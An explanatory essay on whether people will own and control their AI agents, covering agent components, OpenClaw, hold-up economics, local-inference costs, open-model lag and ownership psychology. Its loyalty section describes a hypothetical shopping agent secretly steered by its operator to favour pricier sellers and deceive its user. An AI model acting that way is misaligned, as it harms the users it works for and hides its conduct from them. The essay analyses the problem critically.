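# Will People Insist on Owning and Controlling Their Own AI Agents?

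## What there is to own in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as sending email or editing files. Most people who use AI use a hosted assistant, a service like ChatGPT or Gemini whose model runs on the provider's computers under the provider's rules. But anyone can now run an agent program on their own machine. Some companies also publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so others can download and run these open-weight models too. How many people will go to this trouble is an open question. The answer depends partly on what they would get, since different parties can hold different parts of a single agent.

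Hosted assistants start with a large lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's audience at "our collective 1.2B weekly users". In October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million from a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two totals can't be added to count people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both services.

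Most of these people are not running agents either. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), OpenAI counted a little over 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its hosted products for longer, agent-like work. That is about 3% of its audience. The count probably misses some agent use inside ordinary ChatGPT, but it is still fairer to compare self-run agents with tens of millions of hosted users than with a billion.

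### The parts of an agent

An agent can do something useful only if somebody holds each of five things: the model's weights, the hardware that runs them, the agent software, the stored memory and files, and the passwords and accounts through which the agent acts. The agent software, which engineers also call a harness, is the program around the model that gives it instructions, keeps its memory, and controls which tools it may use.

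*From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, divides a personal AI system into language models, the engine that runs them, the agents' reasoning loops, tools together with memory, and a learning component that improves the rest. This division suits engineers who want to swap components and measure the result. A division meant for questions of ownership should also list passwords separately, because an agent without them can discuss a dentist appointment but can't move it.

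OpenClaw shows how the parts fit together. The developer Peter Steinberger released this open-source agent software in November 2025, and it became a sensation early the next year, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its central part is the gateway, a program that stays on all day and connects the user's chat apps to a model and a set of tools. The gateway can run on a Mac, a Linux machine or a rented server, and it works with models from many companies.

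One person's OpenClaw differs from another's mostly because of a folder of plain text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists in full. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md holds the persona and tone. USER.md describes the user's preferences and relationships, while MEMORY.md and a set of daily logs record what the agent should remember. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. OpenClaw keeps logins, settings and past conversations in a separate directory. The maintainers advise users to back up the text files to a private repository so they can restore what OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* calls the assistant's "mind". To move the agent to a new computer, the user copies the folder and changes a line or so of configuration, but has to copy past conversations separately.

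### Moving a dentist appointment

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on a Mac Mini at home, with Anthropic's Claude as the model, and types "move my dentist appointment to next week" into WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the steps that follow.

WhatsApp's servers carry the message to the gateway. The gateway matches it to an existing conversation and puts it in a queue, so that two runs of the agent can't overwrite each other's work. It then assembles the prompt from OpenClaw's base instructions, a description of the available skills, and the user's text files (by default up to 20,000 characters from each file and 60,000 in all). If somebody wrote down the name of the dental practice and this user's hatred of early mornings in those files, Claude gets both with the prompt.

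The gateway sends the whole bundle to Anthropic, where the trained model runs and produces output, a step called inference. The output at this stage is a structured request to read the calendar. Claude has no connection to the calendar, so the software on the Mac Mini checks that the request has the right form, logs in with credentials from the machine's disk and fetches the entries. A user who wants tighter control can add a hook, which is code that runs before every tool call and can block it.

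The calendar entries go back to Anthropic in another request, and Claude might then output an instruction to open the practice's booking page and fill in the form. Several more rounds like this may follow. Once the page accepts a new time, Claude writes a short confirmation, the gateway passes it to WhatsApp, and the Mac Mini saves a transcript.

The user in this example holds the computer in the cupboard, the agent software, the memory and the passwords, but not the model. Claude's weights stayed on machines that Anthropic controls, and no amount of skill or money would have let the user change that, because Anthropic doesn't release them. Saad-Falcon and Narayan find the same pattern in almost every personal-AI framework, with a thin local layer and the intelligence "leased from someone else's data center". The local layer does little of the computing, but it contains the instructions,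 the memory and the keys to the user's accounts.

Holding the files doesn't keep their contents secret, because Anthropic received the calendar entries and the notes about the user, WhatsApp carried the messages, and the practice has its own record of the booking. Holding a password only gives the user access to a service that another company runs. Google can close a mailbox, and Anthropic can cancel the access key that lets the gateway reach Claude.

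### Four arrangements

Different choices about who holds what give four arrangements, which run from none of the parts in the user's hands to all of them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the model | Who holds the agent software, memory and logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hosted assistant | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Self-run agent, hosted model | Provider | Provider | User |
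| Self-run agent, rented open-weight model | Anyone who downloads them | User or hosting company, on rented machines | User |
| Fully local agent | User, as a downloaded copy | User | User |

Fully hosted assistants now include agents as well as chat windows. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) likened them to OpenClaw. OpenAI also released the source code of the agent software behind dots and Codex, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Part of a hosted product can therefore be freely available, but a person who downloads this code gets neither the model nor whatever a dot has stored about them. Confidential inference is a variant of hosting in which protected hardware is meant to stop the operator from reading users' data.

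The dentist example involves a self-run agent with a hosted model. "Self-run" refers to who administers the software, so the machine can be rented. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, for example, reports that the research group put its agents on virtual machines from the hosting company Fly.io.

With a rented open-weight model, the user's agent software calls a model that many companies could serve. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, offers the Chinese models MiniMax, Kimi and GLM at addresses tied to a particular region, such as the United States. OpenClaw's *Local models* presents this as a middle ground between hosted and local models. A more committed user can rent a bare server and load the weights onto it. Either way, the prompts still go to someone else's machine, but if one host raises its prices or drops the model, the user can switch to another and run the same weights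 there.

Running an agent entirely on one's own hardware can be expensive. As of May 2026, the OpenClaw maintainers recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent set of graphics processors, at about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. They considered a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory slower and adequate only for lighter prompts. *Install a local-first AI agent*, a guide from NVIDIA, which sells such cards, is more favorable to them and recommends running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on that class of card. Both recommendations can be right, because the price of going fully local depends heavily on how slow and limited an agent the user will accept.

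Saad-Falcon and Narayan ran more than a million queries through over twenty local models. For 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning questions, at least one model answered correctly. An actual setup would do worse, since the user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best single model in 2025 answered 71.3% correctly. Cloud models were still better at browser tasks and coding. Filling in a dentist's booking form is a browser task, so it is the kind of work where users give up the most capability by choosing a local model.

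People mix these arrangements. OpenClaw lets users set up a hosted model with a local one as backup, or the reverse, and its maintainers advise keeping hosted models configured even on a machine that runs a local model. Someone with a local model installed may therefore still send nearly everything to Anthropic or OpenAI, so a count of local installations doesn't show how much people use local models.

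### Three senses of owning

People who say they want to own their AI may mean any of three things. Legal ownership means the law treats the AI as theirs to keep or sell. Technical control is the practical ability to change the AI, copy it, switch it off, or stop others from doing so. Psychologists use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that something is "mine", which can exist with or without legal ownership.

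The person with the Mac Mini owns and controls each part of the agent to a different degree. They legally own the computer. They don't own the agent software, since an open-source licence lets them use and alter the code without transferring title to it, but they have almost complete control over their own copy. An independent foundation looks after the OpenClaw project, and OpenClaw says the foundation's donors, including OpenAI, do not own or direct it. The user neither owns nor controls Claude. Still, the whole agent may feel like theirs because they named it, wrote its character into SOUL.md and spent months correcting its memory. If Anthropic retires the model and the replacement answers in a different voice, they may feel that somebody has taken something of theirs, even though they never owned or controlled the model.

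Someone can also have full technical control of an agent without owning the machine it runs on. For example, an employee might set up a fully local agent on an office workstation, but the employer owns the workstation and can ask for it back.

These distinctions affect what a piece of evidence can show. A user who wants title may be content with a contract that guarantees export of their data, but a user who wants control won't be if the provider can still alter the underlying model. If people mostly want the feeling of ownership, a subscription to a hosted assistant with a name and a long memory might be enough.

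### What counts as insisting

People insist on owning or controlling an agent if they accept real expense, extra effort or reduced capability rather than use a hosted assistant. Someone who tells a pollster they would prefer to own their AI, but then uses ChatGPT, isn't insisting. Neither is someone who runs a small model at home because it is cheaper and works just as well for them.

Running an agent shows that people insist on owning it only if they accept expense or effort that a hosted assistant would have spared them, so early enthusiasm for OpenClaw is hard to interpret. *Agents Unleashed* describes hobbyists buying Mac Minis in early 2026 to keep agents running day and night. They spent money and effort, but they were attracted by an agent that stayed on, remembered things and answered on WhatsApp, and those who could find no hosted product like it had no alternative to reject. Dots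 and similar products have since narrowed that gap, so someone who still runs their own agent in late 2026 is better evidence of insistence than someone who installed one in January. Even this evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI launched dots for its Pro and Business Premium subscribers, according to 凤凰网, and people on cheaper plans may run their own agents simply because it costs less.

People can also insist on owning some parts of an agent and not others. An OpenClaw user who pays for Claude does the work of setup and upkeep to hold the software, the memory and the passwords, but leaves the model with Anthropic. This counts as insisting on the parts they hold, if a hosted agent would have served them as well with less trouble. It isn't evidence that they would spend $30,000, or put up with a weaker model, to have the weights at home.

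## Economic theory: when owning an agent beats renting one

Economists developed a theory to explain why one firm buys another instead of signing a contract with it. The theory applies wherever two parties depend on the same asset and can't foresee everything that will happen to it, so we can also use it to work out when it makes sense to own some parts of an agent and rent the rest.

### Residual control rights and hold-up

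*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership of an asset as having the residual rights of control, which is the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Contracts can list some specific rights over an asset, but listing what should happen in every situation would cost too much. Suppose a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book then sells so well that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

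A hosted assistant comes with the same kind of contract. The terms may fix a monthly price, but they are unlikely to specify how the assistant will phrase its answers in two years or how much of a user's history it will draw on. The provider decides these things because it holds the model and the memory.

This matters most when one side has made an investment that is worth less anywhere else. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the plant wants coal with less ash, which is cheaper to burn but more expensive to mine, and the contract doesn't cover ash content. The mine's owner can demand a high price for the cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who foresees it may instead build midway between several mines,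 and pay more for transport for decades to avoid depending on one supplier.

The plant's owner could avoid hold-up by buying the mine. But then the mine's manager has less reason to look for better ways to run it, because the new owner can veto changes or take a share of the gains. So on this theory, when effort is hard to write into a contract, ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more.

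Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a yacht's chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split would give the chef only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and has nothing to bargain with, so the chef gets half, or 120, and learns it. A company that keeps a user's memory but doesn't make the model is like the skipper who owns the yacht, because it adds one more party who can ask for a share.

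### What a user who has taught an agent can lose

A user might spend 15 hours over several months teaching a hosted agent by correcting its drafts, explaining who is who in the family and telling it which invoices to question. If they value their time at $20 an hour and would have to repeat all of this elsewhere, moving to an equally good rival would cost them $300. The provider could therefore worsen its terms by up to $300 in total before leaving became worthwhile, for example by charging an extra $25 a month for a year or by tightening usage limits at the same price.

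The money only moves from the user to the provider, so economists worry more about the teaching that never happens. Suppose the 15 hours make the agent $500 more useful, a gain of $200 after subtracting the value of the user's time. If the provider then takes $300, the user ends up $100 worse off. People who expect this will teach their agents as little as they can, so neither side gets the $200.

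The $300 is a ceiling, and most providers will probably stay well below it. They usually charge everyone the same price, so a provider that raised it to exploit its most committed users would also lose new users, who can leave for free. Reputation also restrains providers, though Grossman and Hart noted that it helps enforce unwritten agreements regardless of who owns the assets.

Still, terms can change a lot at once. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, reports that in June 2026 the coding assistant Copilot began charging subscribers who stayed on its old billing plan 27 requests for each request to Claude Opus, up from 3. The increase may just reflect what the model costs to run, so it isn't proof of hold-up. But a user who had built their working habits around Copilot had to accept it or go through the trouble of switching.

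Now suppose the provider lets the user download the agent's memory as text files. Loading them into a rival's product and fixing what breaks takes two hours, so moving costs $40 instead of $300. This removes almost nine-tenths of the user's exposure, even though the user still doesn't have the model's weights. Someone who keeps the agent's memory in OpenClaw's text files is in much the same position from the first day.

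An export does this only if it contains what the agent has learned. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect an agent to build up tacit knowledge of its user over years of interactions, and note that ChatGPT can already refer to all of a person's past conversations. A page of summary notes would omit most of that. Local software can lock people in too. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, whose author discloses working on a competing tool, criticizes Ollama, a popular program for running local models, for turning standard model files into a form specific to itself.

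Holding the memory also does little for a user who has no suitable model to move it to. Hart observed that buying the coal mine would be worth little if only its current manager could run it. Similarly, if only one company's model can do what a user needs, that company can raise its price no matter who holds the memory.

### The loyalty argument

An agent can also work against its user even when the terms stay the same. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent whose operator has secretly instructed it to favor certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user overpays and can't see why. Under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, this would breach the duty of loyalty. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, calls such assistants "double agents", a term borrowed from the security writer Bruce Schneier.

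Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which a company controls and designs to serve its own business, from agent advocates, which users control and which act only for them. They expect platform agents to be the default, because the big companies already have the users and the data, and they want a return on the billions they have spent on AI. Today's targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and mostly fails, but an agent that knew its user as well as a close friend does could steer that person's choices far more precisely. The user would also have fewer chances to notice, because people who leave all their transactions to an agent do less checking of their own. On Airbnb, by contrast, a guest who has met a host can arrange the next stay directly.

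They propose to make advocates practical through public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, common standards that let agents work with any service, and rules against platforms blocking outside agents. Advocates could run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They consider open-weight models "likely essential", because a company that sells access to a closed model may later change its strategy. They assume that few users will build their own agents, and that small companies will build advocates for everyone else.

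Other writers would leave the agent with the provider but change the provider's duties to the user. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and must act for that person. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers who host assistants for extended use meet this description. Developers control the assistant's behavior and memory, users can't check what the developers do, and users come to rely on them more over time. On this view, a developer that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest, regardless of its terms of service. Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor from this. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) applies similar duties to the agent itself, which would have to disclose conflicts of interest and,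 in serious cases, decline to answer.

If duties like these worked, people could have a loyal agent without owning any of it. Competition might also make agents loyal, since a company funded by subscriptions has reason to advertise that it takes no money from sellers. An ordinary contract that bans paid placement and lets an auditor check might do the same. Lange notes that some legal scholars regard fiduciary duties as only the terms both sides would have agreed to had they bargained over them.

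All of these depend on someone detecting the steering. A user who pays $4 too much for a kettle cannot tell bias from bad luck, so a disloyal provider might not lose customers or face lawsuits. Auditors could detect a pattern across thousands of purchases, and one auditor would cost less than a million users running their own agents. But governments may not require such audits. Kapoor and colleagues thought comprehensive federal AI law in the United States highly unlikely.

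Running an agent oneself only partly protects against disloyalty. Users who run the agent software can read its instructions and delete any that favor a seller, but they can't delete a preference that the developer trained into the model. Downloading the weights stops others from suddenly changing the model, but it doesn't remove any bias the model already has, which is hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues concede that making an agent reliably loyal is far from a solved problem, and that companies selling advocates would have the same profit incentives as platforms. Loyalty is therefore a good reason to want control over an agent's instructions and the freedom to switch models, but a weaker reason to run a model at home.

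### Why renting is usually cheaper

A machine at home costs nearly as much when it sits idle as when it works. Let P be its price in dollars, L its life in years, E the yearly cost of electricity if it ran nonstop, T the number of tokens it could produce in a year of nonstop work, in millions, and u the share of the time it is actually in use. (A token is about three-quarters of an English word.) The owner spends P/L + uE a year and gets uT million tokens, so each million tokens costs

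c = (P/L + uE) / (uT)

Suppose a machine costs $4,000, lasts four years, uses $100 of electricity a year at full load and produces 50 tokens a second. The purchase price comes to $1,000 a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so T, the output in constant use, is about 1,577 million tokens a year. A million tokens then cost (1,000 + 100)/1,577, or about $0.70. At 2% use, which is about half an hour of output a day, they cost (1,000 + 2)/31.5, or about $32, almost all of which pays for idle time.

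A provider avoids this by sharing its machines, which serve one customer while another sleeps and also serve many at once. To produce each token, a machine has to read the model's weights from memory, and a "dense" model requires reading all of them. A data center can read the weights once and use them to produce tokens for many customers, while a home machine reads them for one person.

This limits speed at home. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, takes up 17 gigabytes when compressed. The memory in the latest top-end MacBook Pro delivers 614 gigabytes a second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), so the laptop can read the model about 36 times a second. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) got 15 to 30 tokens a second from that kind of MacBook and from a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop machine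 for AI. Having the Spark guess several tokens ahead and check them together made it about 72% faster. Willison cites 74 tokens a second for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol and 184 for the lighter Luna. Saad-Falcon and Narayan found that data-center chips were also 1.4 to 7.4 times as power-efficient as local chips on the same work.

Owning looks worse at late-2026 prices than in the first example. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that new laptops built for local AI, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, cost up to $6,000. This example keeps the four-year life and the $100 for electricity, and assumes that such a laptop runs Qwen 3.8 27B at the speeds Willison measured.

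| Machine | Cost per million tokens at full use | At 10% use | At 2% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, 50 tokens a second | $0.70 | $6.41 | $32 |
| $6,000, 15 tokens a second | $3.38 | $32 | $159 |
| $6,000, 30 tokens a second | $1.69 | $16 | $79 |
| $6,000, 52 tokens a second (with guessing ahead) | $0.98 | $9.21 | $46 |

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, the $6,000 laptop pays for itself once its owner needs about 30 million output tokens a year, or 82,000 a day, which takes 46 minutes to generate at 30 tokens a second. A chat user won't use that many, but an agent that works in the background all day could.

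That comparison is too favorable to the laptop, though, because the $50 buys a better model than the laptop runs. It is fairer to compare the laptop with a host running the same open-weight model. If the host charged $5 per million tokens, the laptop would have to generate output for nearly eight hours a day to break even.

Most people don't pay by the token. Ackerman gives $20 to $200 a month as the usual range for a Claude or ChatGPT subscription. The laptop costs $125 a month over four years before electricity, about six times as much as the cheapest plan but less than the most expensive one. The cost is lower for someone who needs a good laptop anyway, since only the extra they pay for the AI-ready version counts. But the formula leaves out the owner's time, which at $20 an hour soon adds more to the cost than electricity does.

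On cost alone, then, owning the hardware suits people who use it heavily. Most of the users' own calculations discussed later come from such people.

### How far behind the open models are

An owner also gives up some capability, though estimates of how much vary with the test and the size of the model. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a laptop has, so someone who wants the best of them will normally rent a machine.

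The newest figures put the best open-weight models of any size around six or seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's measurements, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the cyber skills of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In September the lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a smaller lag in cyber skills over the summer, 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

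Estimates vary more on broad measures. In May, Epoch AI put open models' average lag since January at four months on its general index of capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind the leading American models. Part of the disagreement comes from which tests people use. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. It also suggests, as speculation, that the lag on real work is even larger. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts for open models, and a badly configured copy would make those models look worse than they are.

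Laptop-sized models have improved faster than their hardware. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best model that fits on a 128-gigabyte MacBook went from 10 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The investor Tunguz reports that Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August, scored 52, one point above GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had found that a score of 51 matched GPT-5.4, then a little over three months old, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. A laptop model therefore reached GPT-5.4's level on the index about five months after GPT-5.4 was released.

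The gap is probably bigger in daily use, because the index tests full-precision models on hosted machines, and the compressed copy on a laptop typically scores one to three points lower. Small models also compensate for limited knowledge by reasoning at length, which is slow on home hardware. At its default setting, Qwen took 21 minutes to draw Willison a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle was worse. Willison judged that the model would have competed with the best proprietary models a year earlier. That one-year lag is at the pessimistic end of Saad-Falcon and Narayan's estimate in May that open models running on personal hardware were 6 to 12 months behind on most personal tasks.

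How much a lag matters depends on the job. Moving a dentist appointment doesn't get harder each year, so once a local model can do it reliably, the owner loses nothing on that task by staying behind. For someone who wants the best available help with a legal dispute or a large program, a model that lags will always fall short. That person is also more exposed to hold-up, since they have fewer providers to choose from.

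### Who should hold which part

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to an insurance agent's client list, which closely resembles an AI agent's memory. If the insurer owns the list, an insurance agent who works hard to keep clients happy can lose the reward when the insurer raises prices and drives those clients away. If the agent owns the list, he can move the clients to another insurer, but then the insurer has less reason to spend money finding clients. So agents should own the list where renewals depend on their effort. In American property and casualty insurance, where clients renew often, agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums, compared with about 12% in life insurance, where policies run for decades. The pattern fits the theory, although Grossman and Hart acknowledged a rival explanation based on who does the advertising.

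By the same reasoning, users should hold the memory, because most of the effort that makes it valuable is theirs. The case is stronger than for client lists, because the user and the provider can each have a copy of a text file. The provider would lose its lock-in and perhaps some of its reason to build better memory features. The provider has a better claim to keep some of the result where its software does most of the learning by itself.

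Users should also hold the passwords to the accounts their agents use. Hart and Moore define an asset's owner as whoever can exclude others from using it, and a user who can revoke an agent's access can dismiss it at any time. Who owns the agent software hardly matters when it is open source, because anyone can have a copy.

The weights should normally stay with the developer, whose investment created them. Most users have invested nothing in a particular model that they couldn't take elsewhere. The exceptions are users who have trained a model further on their own data or fitted their work closely around its behavior. Hart and Moore concluded that assets that are useless without each other should have one owner, and these users' investment is useless without that exact model. They need weights that nobody can withdraw, but they can still rent the machine, because any host can run an open-weight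 model. Owning the machine makes sense mainly for people who keep it busy or have data they can't trust any host to protect.

If people behave as the theory implies, they will insist most on keeping the memory and the passwords, and least on having the hardware at home. They will also insist more the longer they have used an agent. Someone who leaves in their third year loses much more of what they have taught it than someone who leaves in their first week, unless they can export it.

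## Experiments on the feeling of ownership and the wish for control

Economic theory suggests which parts of an agent people would gain from owning, but people may want to own more or less than that. Psychologists have studied what makes someone feel that a thing is "mine", and economists have measured what people will give up to make a decision themselves. Most of their experiments involved things like mugs, storage boxes and quiz questions, but they are still relevant to AI agents because users may come to feel that even a hosted assistant is theirs.

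### How something comes to feel like "mine"

The standard theory of psychological ownership comes from research on employees. *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, tries to explain why workers come to feel that a job, a project or a whole company is theirs. In their account, people with this feeling also experience the thing as closely connected with the self. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova expected the feeling to make people more responsible and more willing to make sacrifices, but also more possessive. For example, a manager who feels that the organization is hers may refuse to share information or authority.

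*The State of Psychological Ownership* (Pierce, Kostova and Dirks) traces the feeling of ownership to three motives. People like to affect the world around them, they use possessions to define who they are, and they want a place where they feel at home. These motives explain why people can feel ownership at all, and the theory adds three routes to explain why they feel it about one object rather than another. *Exploring human-SAV interaction using large language models* (Guo, Burke and Griggs, 2025) summarizes the routes as controlling the object, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it, for example by naming or designing it.

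Someone who runs OpenClaw takes all three routes. They decide which tools the agent may use, learn over months where it tends to go wrong, and write its character into a file. But a ChatGPT user can also choose a tone, get to know the assistant's habits and spend evenings correcting it. Running the agent at home gives people more control and usually demands more work, so it should produce a stronger feeling of ownership. The theory doesn't rule out that a hosted assistant can produce the feeling too.

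Guo and colleagues hope to use the feeling of ownership as a substitute for legal ownership in shared driverless taxis, which some people are reluctant to use because the car isn't theirs. They wrote four sets of instructions for a chatbot that talks to the passenger. Passengers had a better view of the interface's human-like qualities when it was designed both to seem human and to make the car feel like their own than when they used a control version. An AI company could use the same method to make a subscription feel like a possession.

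### Mugs, towels and storage boxes

The best-known evidence that ownership changes what people will pay comes from a classroom experiment at Cornell University, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). The researchers first had 44 students trade tokens redeemable for cash. About 11 trades should have occurred in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. The researchers then gave a $6 coffee mug to every other student. Because they handed out the mugs by seat, regardless of who wanted one, about 11 should again have changed hands, but in four rounds only 4, 1, 2 and 2 did. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.75.

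Economists call this the endowment effect and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The students didn't show the effect with tokens that could only be exchanged for cash. Because the trading rules were the same for tokens and mugs, Kahneman and colleagues ruled out confusion about the rules as the cause.

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices might come from participants misunderstanding how the experimenter would use their stated prices. When they trained participants thoroughly and let them practice, the gap for mugs disappeared. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in a replication that borrows their title, used similar training and still found the gap, even among participants who had made no obvious mistakes in the paid practice rounds.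 So misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause, though the size of the effect seems to depend on procedure. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, point out that sellers usually get to hold the object while buyers don't, so touch may explain some of the effect attributed to ownership.

The effect also appears outside student samples. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) added an experiment to a representative survey of German households. Interviewers gave each household either a towel or a notebook with a pen, both worth about €5, and offered to swap it for the other at the end of the interview. People swapped in 32% of roughly 2,800 decisions, compared with the half or so expected if owning the item had made no difference. Telling them about the swap in advance did not change the result. Those who kept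 their item were no more loss-averse than those who traded it, which counts against loss aversion, the usual explanation for the effect.

In the German experiment, people who swapped were more likely to have moved house within the country a year later, so the experiment seems to have measured a general willingness to part with what one has. Households with higher incomes swapped less. If the same is true of software, people who are short of money will more readily give up a familiar agent for a cheaper one.

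Making something has a similar effect to receiving it. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had 52 students either assemble a plain IKEA storage box or inspect one already built. Builders bid $0.78 of their own money for the box, and inspectors bid $0.48. In a second experiment, people bid $0.23 for origami they had folded themselves, while others bid only $0.05 for it. The folders' bids were almost as high as the $0.27 that other people bid for origami made by experts.

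People valued their own work more only when it succeeded. Students who built a small Lego set bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's, but those who built a set and then took it apart showed no significant preference for their own. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original finding and identifies psychological ownership as a mechanism.

An agent that takes a weekend to set up should therefore be worth more to its owner than an identical one that came ready-made, provided the setup succeeds. If the owner never gets the agent to read their calendar, for example, the work shouldn't make them value it more. People who enjoy the setup have a further reason to run their own agent, but because it is partly a hobby for them, not all of those hours should be counted as effort they accepted for the sake of ownership.

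Both effects also appear only after a person has the object: people value the mug more once they own it and the box more once they have built it. The experiments therefore suggest that people who already run their own agent will be slow to give it up, but they tell us much less about who will install one. Builders paid 63% more for a storage box, but the difference was only 30 cents, and it would be rash to apply that percentage to a $6,000 laptop.

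### Whether software can be owned like a mug

An agent is mostly files, and people seem to feel less ownership of files than of physical objects. *Digital Goods Are Valued Less Than Physical Goods* (Atasoy and Morewedge, 2018) reports five experiments on this. In one, tourists in Boston posed with an actor dressed as Paul Revere and were offered either a print or a digital copy of the photo at whatever price they chose. Those offered a print paid more. Across the experiments, people expected to feel more ownership of the physical version, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in what they would pay. The difference disappeared when people expected to rent the item instead of buying it.

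This might help explain the appeal of running an agent on a Mac Mini in the cupboard. The agent has a physical location, and its owner can unplug the machine. But Atasoy and Morewedge compared physical and digital versions of passive goods, such as photographs and books. An agent responds, remembers and can be corrected, which gives people other ways to feel that it is theirs. The result for rentals also suggests that people who think of AI as a subscription won't miss having a physical version.

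### Paying to stay in control

People may want control over an agent even if they don't feel that it is theirs. This wish is hard to study in experiments because control is usually useful. Someone who insists on making a decision may simply expect to make it better than anyone else would.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value people place on making a decision from the value of its outcomes. Participants acting as bosses could choose a project themselves or let a subordinate choose. Each boss first stated the lowest effort from the subordinate at which they would delegate. At that level, keeping the decision and delegating it should have been equally attractive. The researchers later presented the payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision to make, and asked the same people what each lottery was worth to them. The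 lottery that matched delegation was worth about 17% more on average. The bosses had delegated only when it paid noticeably better, so they must have valued the decision for its own sake.

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. To earn the most money, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, based on their own stated estimates of who would do better. They did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to control the outcome themselves.

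If an agent is worth $200 a month to its user and the same premium applies, the user would give up $16 to $30 a month for control. If they value their time at $20 an hour, that equals 48 to 90 minutes of upkeep a month, which may be enough for a self-run agent that uses a hosted model. The same $16 to $30 is far less than the $125 a month that a $6,000 laptop costs over four years. The calculation applies a quiz result to a very different setting, but it suggests that a typical wish for control would justify only the cheaper forms of self-hosting.

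A more basic problem with applying these experiments to agents is that participants paid to decide or perform for themselves, whereas people use an agent so that they don't have to. Someone who runs OpenClaw and lets it choose the dentist appointment has delegated the choice just as much as someone who uses a hosted agent, but has kept the power to write the rules, see what happened and switch the agent off. People might value this power as much as making the decision, or hardly at all. A person with an unusually strong need to decide for themselves might avoid agents altogether.

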